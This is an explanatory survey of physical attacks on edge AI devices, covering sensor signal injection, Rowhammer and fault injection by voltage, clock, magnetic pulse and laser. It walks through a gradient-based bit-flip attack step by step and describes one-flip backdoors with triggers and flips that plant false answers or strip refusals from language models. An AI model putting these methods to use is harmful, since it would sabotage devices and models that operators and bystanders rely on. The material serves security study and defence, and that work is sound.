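# Physical tampering with edge AI devices, inference hardware and sensors

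## Who can physically reach an AI system, and what can they change?

Physical tampering with an AI system is deliberate interference with the hardware it relies on: the chip that does its arithmetic, the memory that holds the model, or the sensors that supply its images, sounds and distances. Tampering can make the system fail even when the model is sound and the user's request is innocent, because it can alter a value at any point from the sensor's measurement to the final output. Research on AI security has mostly focused on poisoned training data and misleading inputs. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) observe that this research pays little attention to the device, while engineers who protect devices focus on keys, communication and built-in software rather than on models.

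Most of this subject concerns two techniques, fault injection and signal injection. Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it computes or stores something wrong. Signal injection means sending energy, such as light, sound or radio waves, into a sensor so that it reports a false reading. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues class both as physical attacks in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, separate from attacks through training data or repeated queries to the model.

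Edge devices are the most at risk. They run an AI model where people use it, in a camera, a car or a robot, instead of in a data centre. Manufacturers put models there because decisions come faster, private data stay on the device, and the machine keeps working without a connection. Delivery robots, for example, carry sensors, a computer and motors, and spend the day among strangers. Serve Robotics reports that it has deployed more than 2,000 of them across the United States. Its latest expansion covers neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents (CBS News, *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*, 2026). According to NVIDIA's *How Serve Robotics Achieved 99.8% Success for Last-Mile Autonomous Delivery*, the third generation of these robots runs on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a small on-board computer, and the fleet collects camera images and readings from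 lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

### One camera frame, from light to wheels

The survey *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes the route of a camera image in a way that fits any manufacturer's design. Light from the scene passes through the lens and lands on the image sensor, an array of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. Each element responds more strongly the more light it receives, up to a limit. A strong enough beam pushes the elements to that limit, and that part of the picture loses its detail. Sound can also interfere if the camera has a movable lens, because vibration shifts the lens while the sensor is collecting light.

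At this stage the picture consists of electrical signals, which a readout circuit measures and turns into numbers (analogue-to-digital conversion). Many sensors read the array line by line, so a rapidly flickering light falls on some lines and misses others, adding stripes to the picture that are not in the scene. An attacker can also add a false signal after the light-sensitive part, for instance by inducing a voltage in a wire with radio waves. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) calls such attacks "post-transducer". The converter measures the sum of the real and false signals, and the resulting number does not show which part came from light.

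Other sensors are built in much the same way. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide a modern sensor into a transducer, which turns the physical stimulus into an electrical signal; circuits that amplify, filter and digitise that signal; an interface to the computer; and a power supply. A false signal can enter through any of these parts.

Once the picture is digital, a passer-by has much less opportunity to interfere with it. The sensor sends its numbers over a cable or a circuit-board track to an image signal processor, which fills in the missing colours (each sensor element records only one), reduces noise and scales the picture for the model. In NVIDIA's *Camera Stack* software, this processor is part of NVIDIA's own chip. Somebody who can open the housing could cut into the link and feed in other pictures. An outsider with a lamp still has some indirect influence, because the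 software sets the exposure from the pictures it has just received, so a disturbance in one frame can affect how the camera takes the next.

The chip is a system-on-chip (SoC), a single piece of silicon that combines the general-purpose processor, the accelerator and the controllers for memory and cables. An accelerator is a chip, or here a region of a chip, built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. The working memory, called DRAM, is in separate packages beside the SoC on the same board. DRAM holds each bit (a 0 or 1) as a small electric charge and loses everything when the power goes off.

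The picture now lies in DRAM as a long list of numbers, $x$. A neural network works through it in layers, and Oesch and colleagues write a simple layer as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the weights, the stored numbers that the network learned in training and uses in every computation. The layer multiplies the picture by $W$, adds $b$, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU function). The results, $h$, are the activations, which are specific to this picture and become the next layer's input. The last layer produces something the robot can use, such as a pedestrian's position.

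A disturbance can change a model's weights and activations as they move between components. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a study of Jetson computers, distinguishes three transfers. First, the weights go from the drive into DRAM, typically once, when the application starts. Second, during each computation, every layer's weights go from DRAM to the SoC. Third, every layer's activations go out to DRAM and come back as input for the next layer. The smallest error a disturbance can cause is a bit flip, which changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

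How long a bit flip affects a model depends on where it occurs. A flip in an activation, or in a weight on its way to the accelerator, is a transient fault that affects one computation and then disappears. A flip in the DRAM copy of the weights is a persistent fault that affects every later computation until somebody reloads the model or resets the device. The distinction is somewhat less clear for models that produce text or movement step by step, because they reuse early results in all later steps. Neither fault changes the model file on the drive, so inspecting that file afterwards would not reveal the fault.

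*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how ground robots turn sensor data into movement. Perception finds obstacles, localisation estimates where the robot is, planning chooses a path and control makes the wheels follow it. The paper's main point is that a sensor error does harm only if it persists through all these stages, including sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' data into one estimate of the surroundings. For example, a phantom obstacle that appears in a single frame may never make the robot brake.

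Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, point out that errors can also grow, because a robot acts on its mistake, the action changes what the camera sees, and the next decision starts from a worse position. They add that a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, may produce no visible plan that anyone could check before the robot moves. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, describe tampering at the last stage, outside the model, where devices on the line to a motor alter its commands. The wheels can then turn the wrong way even if the model makes no mistakes.

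Tampering at most of these stages can lead to either missing or wrong output. Jamming a sensor drowns out the genuine signal, while spoofing imitates a genuine reading. A fault in a chip may crash the program or cause silent data corruption, in which the system uses a wrong value without reporting an error. Designers can prepare for missing output, for example by making a robot stop when it loses its camera, whereas a robot that receives a plausible but false picture keeps driving. Missing output can still be dangerous, though. Oesch and colleagues warn that if a chip erases its keys when it detects tampering, an attacker who deliberately triggers the detection may be able to shut down a heart monitor at a critical moment.

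### Changing the scene or changing the signal

A sticker on a road sign can also make a model fail, but this is a different problem from tampering with the device. The camera records the sticker accurately and the data reaches the model uncorrupted, but the model misinterprets it. Xiao and colleagues exclude such "physical adversarial examples" from their survey because they exploit no weakness of the sensor.

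Physical tampering covers attacks that make a sensor's output misrepresent the physical quantity it measures, as well as alterations to the hardware behind the sensor. For example, a flickering light can add stripes to a camera's image, and a radio wave can add brightness where there was none. A sticker in the scene doesn't produce a false reading, because the camera records it accurately.

Some researchers define sensor attacks more broadly. Liu and colleagues distinguish a printed instruction that the camera reads correctly from a corrupted signal, but both they and Feng and colleagues classify adversarial patches as sensor attacks. Limiting the term to corrupted signals seems preferable because the remedies differ. Better filters, shielding or circuits can keep out an injected signal. A better camera would only record a sticker more sharply, so the remedy has to come from changing the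 model or how much the robot relies on signs.

Some attacks are close to the line between tampering with a sensor and changing the scene it records. Kühr and colleagues discuss lasers pointed at a traffic light, which change the scene, and lasers shone into the camera, which change the signal, though the equipment might be identical. Infrared light is harder to classify because people can't see it but many image sensors respond to it. If the camera is meant to record what people see, the reading is false and the case counts as tampering.

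### Four kinds of access

**The holder of the device** has the widest choice of attacks. The holder may be a thief or, as Horvath and colleagues also consider, the legitimate owner, who wants the model to drop its safeguards. A holder can read the storage, connect to the debug ports that engineers use for testing, and inject faults by disturbing the chip through its supply voltage, its clock or a magnetic pulse. With a laboratory, the holder can also open the chip's package and place fine probes on the circuits. Possession does not automatically give control, because a locked-down device starts only approved software and has its debug ports disabled. Fault injection is of interest because it may work when these easier routes are closed. Where they are open, Horvath and colleagues note, an attacker can just put a different model on the drive.

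**A passer-by** cannot touch the device and has to aim light, sound or radio waves at it. Most of the studies that Xiao and colleagues review assume this attacker. The passer-by cannot see the sensor's output and must judge success by what the machine does, such as stopping suddenly or changing an indicator light. An attacker who can obtain an identical device can make up for some of this by studying it beforehand. Attacks that use light also need a clear line of sight to the camera, which is hard to keep when the target is moving.

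**Suppliers and repairers** both have legitimate access to the hardware, suppliers before it reaches the customer and repairers with the customer's permission. Serve Robotics tells its investors that it relies substantially on outside companies to supply parts for its robots and to manufacture them, which is normal in the industry. One of those companies, or a single employee, could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a circuit. Feng and colleagues explain that ordinary testing tends to miss a Trojan because the chip can work normally until a very specific trigger activates the change. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists GPUs and TPUs among the possible hosts. It also describes the link between a computer's main processor and its GPU as a weak spot. Someone with physical access, such as a repairer, can copy a whole model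 from that link if the traffic is unencrypted.

**A user who shares the hardware** can tamper with it without going near it. Islam and colleagues consider accelerators that run jobs for several customers at once, where one customer's program might corrupt another's model. This belongs with physical tampering, even though the attacker only runs software, because the program exploits a physical effect in the memory. In the method called Rowhammer, very rapid reads of some DRAM rows disturb the charge in neighboring rows until bits flip. The program reads only memory it is allowed to read, but the damage appears in memory it could never have written to, so software safeguards that check write permissions don't detect the attack.

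This last case is also why access alone does not reliably rank attackers from weak to strong. Oesch and colleagues order attackers roughly by the access they need, from people who can only choose inputs to people with a laboratory, but stress that the order is not strict, since software alone can trigger some faults. They treat the supply chain as a separate scenario. They also ask that any security claim state the attacker's time, equipment, number of attempts and number of captured devices; "resistant to tampering" means little without those figures.

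### Why edge devices are more exposed than data centres

A guarded data centre keeps out most holders and passers-by, but it doesn't protect against a bad supplier. If a cloud provider rents out shared accelerators, an attacker can also become a customer and run programs on the same hardware as other customers. An edge device usually runs fewer strangers' programs, but it is exposed to holders, passers-by and bad suppliers.

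Some exposure is unavoidable. A manufacturer can lock the computer in a metal case, but a camera needs an opening to see the street, and a laser can enter through it. Edge devices also have little computing power to spare and often have to respond within a fixed time. Horvath and colleagues note that a separate program to check the model's inputs and outputs may therefore need too much computing power or time. Such a program would also run on the same hardware, where the same kind of fault could disable it.

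The robots in a fleet often run identical models on identical boards. Oesch and colleagues regard this as a separate risk, because an attacker who extracts the model from one stolen robot can use that model to prepare attacks on all the others. The owner would therefore have to protect every robot in the fleet.

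## Why can one wrong bit ruin a neural network?

A computer stores each weight of a neural network as a short row of bits. Flipping one bit may change the weight by a thousandth, while flipping another multiplies it by tens of thousands. The damage therefore depends heavily on which bit flips and on the number format.

### How a computer stores a weight

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. The 16-bit version has one bit for the sign ($s$), five for the exponent ($e$) and ten for the digits after the point ($m$, the mantissa). Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, write its value as

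$$v = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-15} \times (1.m)$$

For a weight of 0.5, which is $2^{-1}$, the exponent $e$ is 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, $e$ becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. A flip in the last bit of the mantissa would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005.

Formats with more exponent bits allow even larger jumps. The 32-bit format and BF16, a 16-bit format that many accelerators use for language models, both have eight exponent bits. In either format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

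Edge devices often use 8-bit integers (INT8) instead, because they take less memory and the arithmetic is faster. Converting a trained model to such a format is called quantisation. The computer stores a whole number for each weight, plus a scale $\Delta$ that many weights share:

$$w = \Delta \left(-2^7 b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i b_i\right)$$

The top bit, $b_7$, counts as −128, which lets the format represent negative numbers. With a scale of 0.01, the computer stores 0.5 as 50, or 00110010. Flipping the top bit gives −78, so the weight becomes −0.78. This is the largest change a single flip can make to this weight, and the result is still an ordinary size for a weight. Any combination of flips leaves the value between −1.28 and 1.27.

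### How the error spreads

Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 and multiplies them by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. The products add up to 0.36, and because this sum is positive, the ReLU function passes it on unchanged. If the first weight becomes 32,768, the neuron passes on about 19,661 instead.

Every neuron in the next layer that uses this value multiplies it by its own weight and adds the product to a few much smaller terms. A positive weight makes the output huge, while a negative weight pushes the sum far below zero, so ReLU outputs zero. The resulting pattern of huge values and zeros depends on the network's weights and hardly at all on the rest of the image. By the last layer, the classifier may give the same answer for almost any camera image.

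The 8-bit error does much less damage. With a first weight of −0.78, the neuron's sum is −0.41, which ReLU turns into zero. The network loses one neuron's contribution for this picture, and most networks have enough spare capacity to tolerate that.

Floating-point formats also reserve an exponent of all ones for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation. Adding or multiplying anything by NaN gives NaN, so a NaN in a single weight can spread through the layers until the output contains no usable numbers.

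### How many weights are vulnerable

Before 2019, researchers mostly regarded neural networks as tolerant of damage, since deleting many weights or adding slight noise causes little loss of accuracy. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested whether this tolerance extends to single bit flips. They examined 19 image classifiers and called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. They tried every bit of every weight in the eight smallest models, but for the largest they flipped only the top exponent bit in a sample of 20,000 weights.

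Hong and colleagues found that 40% to 51% of the weights were vulnerable in nearly all the models they tested. Most models had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit removed over 90% of the model's accuracy. In the five models where they compared the direction of the flips, every damaging flip changed a 0 to a 1. Trained weights are usually smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is already 0, and changing a 1 to a 0 in another bit can only shrink them.

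The vulnerable share is about half because a negative weight that grows enormously usually produces a negative sum, which ReLU sets to zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a similar function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share in a small model rose from 50% to 99%. Capping activations at 6 cut the share in the classifier AlexNet from 47% to 3%.

These were simulations. Hong and colleagues also estimated what Rowhammer could do, using a database of bit flips that other researchers had recorded in 12 memory chips, but they did not carry out the attack on the memory of a running model.

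### Random flips and chosen flips

Even in a vulnerable weight, most bits are harmless. Hong and colleagues found that 42.1% of the weights in the classifier VGG16 were vulnerable at the top exponent bit, which is one of the 32 bits in each weight. An attacker who flips a bit at random therefore has about a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage.

A random bit flip is much less likely to ruin a quantised model. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When they chose the bits deliberately, 13 flips among 93 million bits reduced accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing on ImageNet, a test set with 1,000 categories.

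Trying every combination of 13 bits would be impossible. Their search instead uses gradients, the same quantities that guide training. A gradient estimates how much the model's error (the loss, $\mathcal{L}$) would change if one number changed slightly. Training follows gradients to reduce the loss, and the attack follows them to increase it:

1. The attacker runs a few hundred images through a copy of the model and records its normal answers. The loss measures how far later answers depart from these, so the search needs no training data or correct labels.
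2. The attacker calculates the gradient for every bit. By the integer formula above, the gradient for bit $i$ is $2^i \Delta$ times the gradient for the whole weight (with a minus sign for the top bit), so high bits in influential weights rank first.
3. The sign of the gradient shows which direction would do harm. A 0 is worth flipping if the gradient is positive, and a 1 if it is negative.
4. In each layer, the attacker flips the highest-ranked bit, measures the actual loss, and restores the bit. This test is necessary because a gradient describes small changes and a bit flip may be a large one.
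5. The attacker compares the layers, keeps the single flip that raised the loss most, and starts again from the damaged model.

Small errors from several flips add up in this way, and early errors can grow as later layers process them. In another classifier, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy on a ten-category test to the level of random guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. Storing the weights in six or four bits instead of eight did not consistently protect the network.

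Quantisation therefore protects well against a random flip but poorly against an attacker who can choose a dozen. That attacker needs a copy of the weights and a way to flip those particular bits, and the 2019 study only simulated the flips. *DeepHammer* (2020) addressed the second requirement by checking each candidate bit against a record of the flips that the victim's memory could produce. If no memory location allowed the bit to flip in the right direction, the search tried another bit.

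### One pulse, millions of flipped bits

Faults in real hardware are often less precise than a single flipped bit. Breier and colleagues tested the effect of a magnetic pulse on a memory chip holding part of a model. They used four image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11), each in 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point and 8-bit and 4-bit integer formats.

The chip held 4 MB and most of the models were larger, so the team divided the weights into pieces. They loaded one piece onto the chip, applied a single pulse, read the damaged data back and put it into an otherwise intact model. They then ran the model on an ordinary GPU that the pulse had not touched, to classify 4,096 ImageNet pictures. They repeated this for 352 pieces.

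A pulse corrupted between 6% and 7.5% of the bits on average, or more than two million bits. The rate was similar for all four formats, so the differences in accuracy mostly reflect how each format responds to damage. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the percentage of pictures for which the model's top prediction was correct.

| Model and format | No fault | Fault in first layers | Fault in middle layers | Fault in last layers |
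|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit float | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11, 16-bit float | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.8 |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.07 | 65.0 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 74.7 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 22.2 |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 72.6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 53.1 |
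| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 6.4 |

Floating-point models collapsed in almost every case. The exception in the table was 16-bit VGG-11, which survived only when the fault hit its short final piece. Damaged exponents caused the collapses. In the 32-bit models, about 1.3% of the weights in a damaged piece became NaN, and others reached values around $10^{38}$. In the 16-bit models, only about 0.1% became NaN, but the range of the weights still grew about a millionfold.

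Integer models did better, but the roughly 70% accuracy reported for VGG-11 applies only to faults in its middle layers. Most of that model's weights are in a single layer that takes up about 98 MB in 8-bit form, and Breier and colleagues calculate that one pulse changed only about 0.6% of that layer's weights. When the same kind of pulse hit the small first layers, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing in every format. Both the 8-bit format and the size of the large layer helped VGG-11. The much smaller ResNet-18 lost nearly all its accuracy wherever the fault occurred.

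The type of fault may also have limited the damage to the integer models. Many damaged bytes ended up with all or nearly all of their bits set to 1. In the signed format that Breier and colleagues specify, eight ones stand for −1, although they describe such a byte as the largest value an integer format can hold. A weight damaged in this way therefore ends up close to zero, where it does little harm. A chip whose faults tended to flip only the top bit could do more damage to integer models than this one did.

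The chip had no error correction, and the model did not run on the damaged device. This allowed a clean comparison of formats, but a complete edge device could behave differently.

### Wrong answers for chosen inputs

Ruining a model is conspicuous, so an attacker may prefer one that works normally except in a particular case, which requires a more modest change to the weights. Hong and colleagues looked for single bit flips that made a classifier mislabel one chosen picture while reducing its overall accuracy by less than 5%. Such flips were rarer than destructive ones but still numerous. In AlexNet, about 8,000 would make the model label a chosen picture from one category as a specific other category.

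A backdoor extends this to any input that contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with the example of a model that reads speed-limit signs as stop signs when the trigger is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, but a bit flip can plant one after training, when the model is already in use.

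One flipped bit can be enough because the attacker also designs the pattern that triggers the error. Suppose a neuron near the end of the network barely activates for ordinary pictures. A flip that strengthens its connection to the "stop sign" output then changes very little until somebody shows the camera a pattern that activates the neuron strongly, which pushes the network toward answering "stop sign".

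Li and colleagues report that their attack, OneFlip, needs only one bit flip in a full-precision model, whereas earlier methods needed tens or hundreds. In figures CISO2CISO quotes from their paper, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-flip backdoor method for quantised models.

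These attacks are harder to carry out in real memory than in simulation. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) carried out the first complete backdoor attack on actual hardware and argued that many simulated attacks required bit flips that real memory could not produce. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that hammering also flips bits that the attacker did not want to change.

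In a retest on three modules of DDR4 memory, a type common in desktop computers, OneFlip worked well against a small classifier on the module with the fewest weak spots. On the worst module, the trigger succeeded only 67% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell from 90% to 64%, a drop an owner would probably notice. With a larger classifier, accuracy dropped to between 53% and 75% on all three modules.

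Roy and colleagues' own attack accounts for the unwanted flips. They record which bits flip in a given module, then place the model's data so that all the flips together produce the backdoor. The trigger then worked about 90% of the time on every module, and accuracy stayed above 83%. For 8-bit models, the attack needed between 70 and 434 flips, far more than one.

The flips also account for only part of the 90%. The trigger was a conspicuous patch optimised to mislead the model, and it fooled the undamaged small classifier 49% of the time in 32-bit format and 62% in 8-bit format. The attacker must also be able to run programs on the victim's machine, have a copy of the model and have had time to map the memory. Reloading the model removes the backdoor, as it does other faults in memory.

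### Language models

Simulations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a few wrong bits can ruin a language model with billions of weights. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked 4-bit versions of four models with between 7 and 13 billion weights. Flipping between 1 and 24 bits reduced each model to about the level of guessing on a broad multiple-choice exam. A single flip lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 39.5% to 23.5%, where guessing gives 25%.

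Certain activations in language models are far larger than the rest, and weights that multiply them have an outsized effect. Almalky and colleagues located such weights in a public model with public data, without calculating gradients. They argue that the same positions will be vulnerable in any model with the same architecture, even if its owner keeps the weights secret. The same flips damaged performance on many different tasks, which supports part of this claim, but the reported tests used the public models themselves, not privately retrained versions.

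In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) used between 3 and 14 bit flips to make three language models give a false answer of the attacker's choice to two factual questions, such as who was the first president of the United States. Their search rewards flips that make the false answer more likely and penalises those that damage unrelated tasks. It also excludes any flip that would push a weight beyond the normal range for its layer. A jump from 0.5 to 32,768 is useful for sabotage, but it is a hindrance when the aim is a specific false answer, because enormous values tended to crash the program or wreck the model.

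Plausible false answers took fewer bit flips than absurd ones. One flip made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first, while making it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese given name, took eight. The absurd answers also had larger side effects: the model scored 48% on a trivia test with two plausible false answers, but 32% with two unrelated ones, which took 32 flips. Guo and colleagues do not list the untouched models' scores beside these, so it is hard to say how noticeable the attack would be.

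Bit flips can affect a model's safeguards as well as its facts. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few flips made language models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

These two studies provide less evidence from hardware. Almalky and colleagues only simulated their bit flips. Guo and colleagues describe a Rowhammer set-up with DDR3 memory, an older type, and a test on a DDR4 module, but they report no separate results for models damaged by Rowhammer. Large models usually run from a GPU's own memory, which the GPUHammer attack has shown is also vulnerable to Rowhammer.

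### Accidental faults

Bits also flip without an attacker. Radiation, for example, can change a stored value. If no check catches the change, the result is silent data corruption. The program keeps running, because 32,768 is a valid number to multiply by.

Accidental bit flips are more like a blind attacker's than like those chosen by a gradient search, so a single one usually does little damage. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a classifier's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by at most 5%. This doesn't hold for every number format, though. If each random flip in a 32-bit model has a 1.3% chance of causing serious damage, as in the VGG16 estimate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent flips does so is about 74%.

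Simpler formats also help against accidental faults. Breier and colleagues summarise a 2020 radiation study that compared a 32-bit network with one whose weights had a single bit each. The one-bit network was about 39% less sensitive to radiation faults, but when a fault did affect its output, it was somewhat more likely to choose the wrong category.

These experiments measure how much damage a fault does, but an operator's risk also depends on how often faults occur and how long they last. A flipped bit in a stored weight lasts until the device reloads its weights, which may not happen for weeks on a robot that stays switched on. Regular checks of the stored weights can shorten that period, whether the flip was an accident or an attack.

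## How do voltage, clock, electromagnetic and laser faults make a chip miscompute?

A digital chip computes in steps, and a clock signal sets the pace. At each tick, small storage cells called registers send their bits through a network of logic gates, and at the next tick another set of registers stores the result. The gates need time to settle on an answer, so the time between ticks, $T$, must satisfy

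$$T \ge t_{\text{gates}} + t_{\text{setup}}$$

Here $t_{\text{gates}}$ is the time the slowest signal takes to pass through the gates, and $t_{\text{setup}}$ is the time a bit must hold steady before a register can store it. If the next tick comes too soon, the register stores an unfinished result, and later steps use it as if it were correct.

### Four ways to cause a fault

A clock glitch makes $T$ too short for one tick, while a voltage glitch makes $t_{\text{gates}}$ too long because transistors switch more slowly at a lower supply voltage. Suppose the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, the gates need 8 and the setup time is 0.5. If a brief voltage dip makes the gates take a quarter longer, they need 10 nanoseconds, the total rises to 10.5, and the register stores its value too early. In a simple adder, carries travel from the lowest bit to the highest, so the highest bits, which affect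 the number's value most, settle last and are the most likely to be wrong.

If the unfinished value is part of an instruction rather than a number, the processor carries out a different instruction or none at all. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) lists skipped instructions, corrupted data and bypassed security checks among the effects of voltage glitches.

Electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) uses a coil held close to the chip. A sudden magnetic pulse from the coil induces currents in the chip's wiring, much as one winding of a transformer induces current in the other. These currents disturb the voltage in one region of the chip, which can delay signals there or flip a stored bit. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) note in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* that nobody fully understands how a pulse produces a wrong bit in any commercial chip.

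A laser acts on individual transistors. Infrared light passes some way into silicon and frees electric charge where the silicon absorbs the light. A transistor that should block current then conducts for a moment. A fast memory cell consists of two small circuits that keep each other's values fixed, one at 0 and the other at 1, so a short current on one side can flip both values.

*How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) compares the four techniques by cost, precision and the access they require. The table summarises its findings.

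| Technique | What the attacker must reach | Area affected | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | The power supply line | Usually the whole chip | From $30 |
| Clock glitch | An external clock signal | Everything that uses that clock | From $130 |
| Magnetic pulse | The chip's surface, with its package intact | One region | $3,300 for a pulse generator, $30,000 for a full bench |
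| Laser | Bare silicon, after removing the package | Down to a single bit | $100,000 for a full bench, though one design cost under $500 |

Clock glitching fails on chips that generate their own clock. Removing a chip's package for a laser attack can destroy the chip, and the silicon may also need thinning. Electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) needs neither an external clock nor package removal, which is probably why so many recent experiments on AI hardware use it.

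Some glitches need no contact with the device. Many processors let software adjust their voltage and clock speed to save power, and Breier and Hou describe attacks that push these controls past their safe limits. *DeepStrike* (2021) demonstrated an attack on a neural network running on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a customer can rearrange. The attacker's circuits, on another part of the same chip, drew enough power to disturb the network's voltage, and its accuracy fell significantly.

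### How a brief fault reaches the answer

The first fault-injection experiments on neural networks used microcontrollers, small single-chip computers like those in appliances. *DeepLaser* (2018) used a laser to make the chip skip instructions in the functions that produce a network's activations. The networks were tiny, and according to later researchers, an attacker had to disturb more than half the neurons in the last hidden layer to succeed more than half the time.

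A single fault can do far more damage if it hits the program's control flow. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, used magnetic pulses and a laser on a microcontroller that sorted pictures of clothing into ten categories, with 77% accuracy on 100 test pictures. The network's first layer applied 32 filters to each picture in a loop, and skipping one instruction ended the loop early. Accuracy dropped to about 10%, the level of guessing, if the loop stopped at the first filter, but hardly changed if it stopped after the seventeenth, because the earlier filters had already picked out most of what the network needed.

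Stopping at the first filters also made the network repeat its previous answer, because the memory still held results from the previous picture. Gaine and colleagues warn that a device that checks identities might therefore admit an intruder right after an authorised person. Clearing the memory between pictures would prevent this.

They also corrupted single biases, the numbers that a layer adds to its weighted sums. One wrong bias reduced accuracy to between 26% and 41% with the laser, and to between 35% and 56% with magnetic pulses. In one case the network classified about half of the pictures as T-shirts. Disabling a layer's ReLU function did less damage, lowering accuracy to 74% with the laser and 61% with pulses.

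Faults can also corrupt weights as the processor reads them from storage. A microcontroller keeps its weights in flash memory, which retains data without power. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes how a laser aimed at this memory during a read changes chosen 0s to 1s in the output. The stored weights don't change, so the fault is gone at the next read.

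### Glitching a grid of multipliers

Larger accelerators organise the arithmetic differently. Google's TPUs use a systolic array, a grid of connected cells that each multiply and add. New data enter the grid while earlier data are still moving through it, which avoids repeated memory accesses (Rech, 2024).

In a common design, each cell holds one weight, $w$. At every tick it receives an activation, $a$, from the cell on its left and a running total, $s$, from the cell above. It computes

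$$s' = s + wa$$

and passes the new total down and the activation to the right. The totals that leave the bottom of the grid become the layer's outputs. The effect of a fault therefore depends on which number it hits. A wrong total spoils one output. A wrong activation moves along its row and can spoil an output in every column it has yet to cross. A wrong weight stays in its cell and affects every input until the chip loads the next set of weights.

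In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) attacked a network that recognised handwritten digits using a systolic array in an FPGA. A single clock glitch reduced the network's accuracy from 94.7% to an average of between 7.7% and 14.7%, depending on the digit attacked.

The glitch hit the step after the systolic array, called argmax, which goes through the ten scores and keeps the highest one so far. A glitch while the circuit compares the score for "7" makes it skip that score, so if 7 scored highest, the network picks the runner-up. Malik and colleagues report that this worked 80% to 87% of the time for a chosen digit and left the other scores unchanged. These percentages equal the drops in accuracy from 94.7%. Always skipping one digit out of ten would lower overall accuracy by only about a tenth, so the reduced accuracies presumably apply to pictures of the digit under attack.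 The experiment shows that the small circuit after a systolic array can be its weak point, but it did not measure how the array itself responds to a glitch.

An earlier clock-glitch experiment came closer to that. In *Derailed* (2024), Ordoñez and Yang glitched the multiplying units of an AMD accelerator design on an FPGA. The accelerator ran three standard image classifiers, each with 1,000 categories. It computed the final scores in order, up to 16 at a time, so the timing of the glitch determined which scores were wrong. Glitches sent 93% of images to a chosen group of categories in ResNet-50, 92% in MobileNetV2 and 81% in InceptionV1.

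### The Neural Compute Stick 2

In FPGA experiments, researchers can build the glitching circuit into the chip, but they can't do this with a finished product. One such product, the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, is an accelerator on a USB stick, and Intel has not published the chip's internal layout.

*Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Bhasin, Jap and colleagues, 2025) tested whether magnetic pulses could make the device misclassify inputs. The researchers removed its plastic case, ran a small digit-recognition network and fired bursts of pulses at different points on the chip. Of ten million injections, most of those that had any effect caused errors such as crashes or failures to load the model. The researchers then repeated the promising cases 100 times. About 21% of the repeated injections produced a wrong answer, 32% caused a system error and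 47% had no effect.

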